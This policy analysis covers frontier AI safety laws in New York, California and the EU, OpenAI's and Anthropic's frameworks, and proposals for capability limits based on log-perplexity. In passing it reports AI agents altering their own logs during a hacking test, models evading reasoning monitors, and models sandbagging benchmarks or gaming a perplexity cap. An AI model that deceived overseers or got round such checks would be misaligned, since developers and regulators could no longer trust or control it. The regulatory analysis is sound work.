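New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles California's. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which can happen before release.

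Developers have to report a critical safety incident "within seventy-two hours". Such incidents include loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, if this causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach would not have qualified on either ground, since nobody reported an injury. California's law also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents in that breach altered some of their logs during a test of hacking, not of deception, so OpenAI might have had to report it under that clause. Lawmakers who want warning of disasters should probably require developers explicitly to report serious escapes, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

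Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has also started to build its enforcement staff, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The governor has said that the state could later require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler's Newsday article *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

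New York's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, so New York officials might know about a near miss that officials in other states and other developers don't. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

Both laws may miss important models because they measure size by the number of operations used in training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan counts operations as the statutes do, those models are not "frontier models" under either state's law. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold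 ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and would cover more of them.

### Europe and models that stay in-house

The AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, extends this duty across the "entire model lifecycle", including development before a model reaches the market. Signatories assess risks as they go, run lighter tests at chosen points, and give the regulator a Model Report before release. California's transparency reports, by contrast, go to the public.

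It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company never puts on the market. The Act's articles exclude research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, which supports leaving such models out. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that help courts interpret the articles) adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model in "purely internal processes", provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

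The argument that the Act covers unreleased models relies on the same recital, which goes on to say that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Act also requires developers to address risks that come from development, which would be odd if its obligations never applied during development.

The narrower reading fits the articles better, and a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. But few leading models are likely to remain purely internal for long. A model that writes much of a chatbot's code is arguably essential to providing the chatbot, even if customers never use that model. The exclusion applies most clearly to a research prototype in a test, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

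### What OpenAI's legal framework covers

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and European law and called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents treat unreleased models differently.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | New frontier models and significant agents, whatever the training compute | Models that meet the legal definitions |
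| Internal models | Some safeguards at High, all of them at Critical | "In some cases", for certain risks |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for self-improvement only | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| If the risk is too high | Development halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No deployment without further safeguards |

The risk processes in OpenAI's governance framework apply to released models. They apply to internal models only "in some cases", which OpenAI does not list, and only to the risk that a model gets around oversight. Under this wording, the processes could cover a coding agent that evades its monitors at the company, but not an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan a biological attack. A separate part of the document sets out protections against the theft of unreleased weights.

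California's SB 53 calls for a plan to manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The wording of OpenAI's governance framework is narrower and covers only that risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may address the other risks, but the company has named the governance framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under SB 53.

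That choice may have made the halt rule unenforceable under SB 53, which requires a developer to comply with its official framework. If OpenAI continued to develop a Critical model without adequate safeguards, it would break the Preparedness Framework, but California's attorney general would have to show that it had also broken the governance framework. The attorney general could cite OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together describe" its practices, or argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages risk. Either argument would be harder to make than showing that OpenAI had broken a halt rule in its official framework.

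The governance framework is more complete on loss of control. A model reaches the second tier if it can do an expert's sustained work and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control. Under its older framework, OpenAI studies these abilities but sets no thresholds for them. The new tiers help the company describe the danger better, but they do not specify the safeguards required at each one.

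### The federal government

The federal rules are voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

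Early access could reveal a dangerous ability before the public can use the model. It does not cover a model that a company uses internally for six months and never releases, and for other models it may come after most of their internal use.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is more promising for internal models. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If these cover isolation, monitoring and staff access, they would apply to the stages that the June order leaves out. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have to check each company against its own rules.

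Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to go further. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei thinks states should mostly be free to set stricter rules, and complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability to lawsuits matters because a court could award damages far larger than the fines in California or New York.

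### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

These laws all let developers choose many of their own thresholds, so a strict company and a lax one can both comply. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. Two months later, the company's chief scientist proposed a specific measurement.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests comparing developers' models by how well they predict text. Suppose a model reads a passage one token at a time and gives the token that comes next a probability *p*. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, and a lower value means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69.

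Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rises only from 49.7% to 50.7% across this range. The change looks tiny because most tokens are easy to predict. The rest are likely to be hard, such as those in the next step of an argument that the model must understand to continue.

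Developers might cross the range quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. Crossing the range would take 11 months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, so developers would need to agree on a limit before any of them reached the range.

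Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross a first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's reasoning. In their post of 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea for OpenAI. They proposed "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

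Unlike the thresholds in today's frameworks, a general limit based on log-perplexity does not depend on a list of known dangers. A company that relies on such a list can miss a new danger because it has no test for it. It is also hard for a model to underperform deliberately on log-perplexity, because the score comes from the probabilities the model gives before it has learned to act as an agent.

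However, Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, concluded that OpenAI's two principles were a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His conclusion seems too harsh on Pachocki's version, which calls for both a number and a milestone, but it is fair until developers agree on them.

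### Whether perplexity would work as a limit

Even an agreed numerical limit would mean different things at different companies. Models break text into tokens in different ways, and Anthropic's use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 182, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second model appears to be far past the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. Developers would also need to use the same test passages, since OpenAI took its own from its private code.

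Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might have to train the model further to see what it could do.

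A cap on finished models also lets companies accumulate better training methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient during a year-long cap, a company could use the full gain in its first training run afterwards. Someone who stole the methods, or a party that broke the agreement, could use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on training algorithms as well. They still support a cap alone, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a delay gives people more time to prepare and developers could lift the limit gradually.

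### Anthropic's answer

On 4 December, Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

A cap on loss has an important weakness because loss covers only pretraining. A company could stop at the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at hacking or AI research. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher this way. If so, the cap would miss much of the progress that worries both companies most.

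Kaplan's paper also tracks the ECI, an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines models' results on many benchmarks. Because the index measures finished models, it captures gains from reinforcement learning. But models can become too capable for a benchmark to measure, or deliberately fail it. Using both measures would make progress harder to miss, since a company would have to hide it in two different ways.

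Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses self-improvement more directly by tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. The oversight measure is especially useful for a shared threshold because it covers safeguards as well as models. Developers would still have to decide how much automation is too much, what level of oversight would justify more, and who could tell them to stop.

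Developers could give a common limit some legal force without waiting for Congress by writing it into the frameworks they publish under SB 53. California could then fine a company that crossed it. A company could still amend its framework before crossing the limit, so the developers' agreement would need its own rule on how much notice a company must give before changing the limit.
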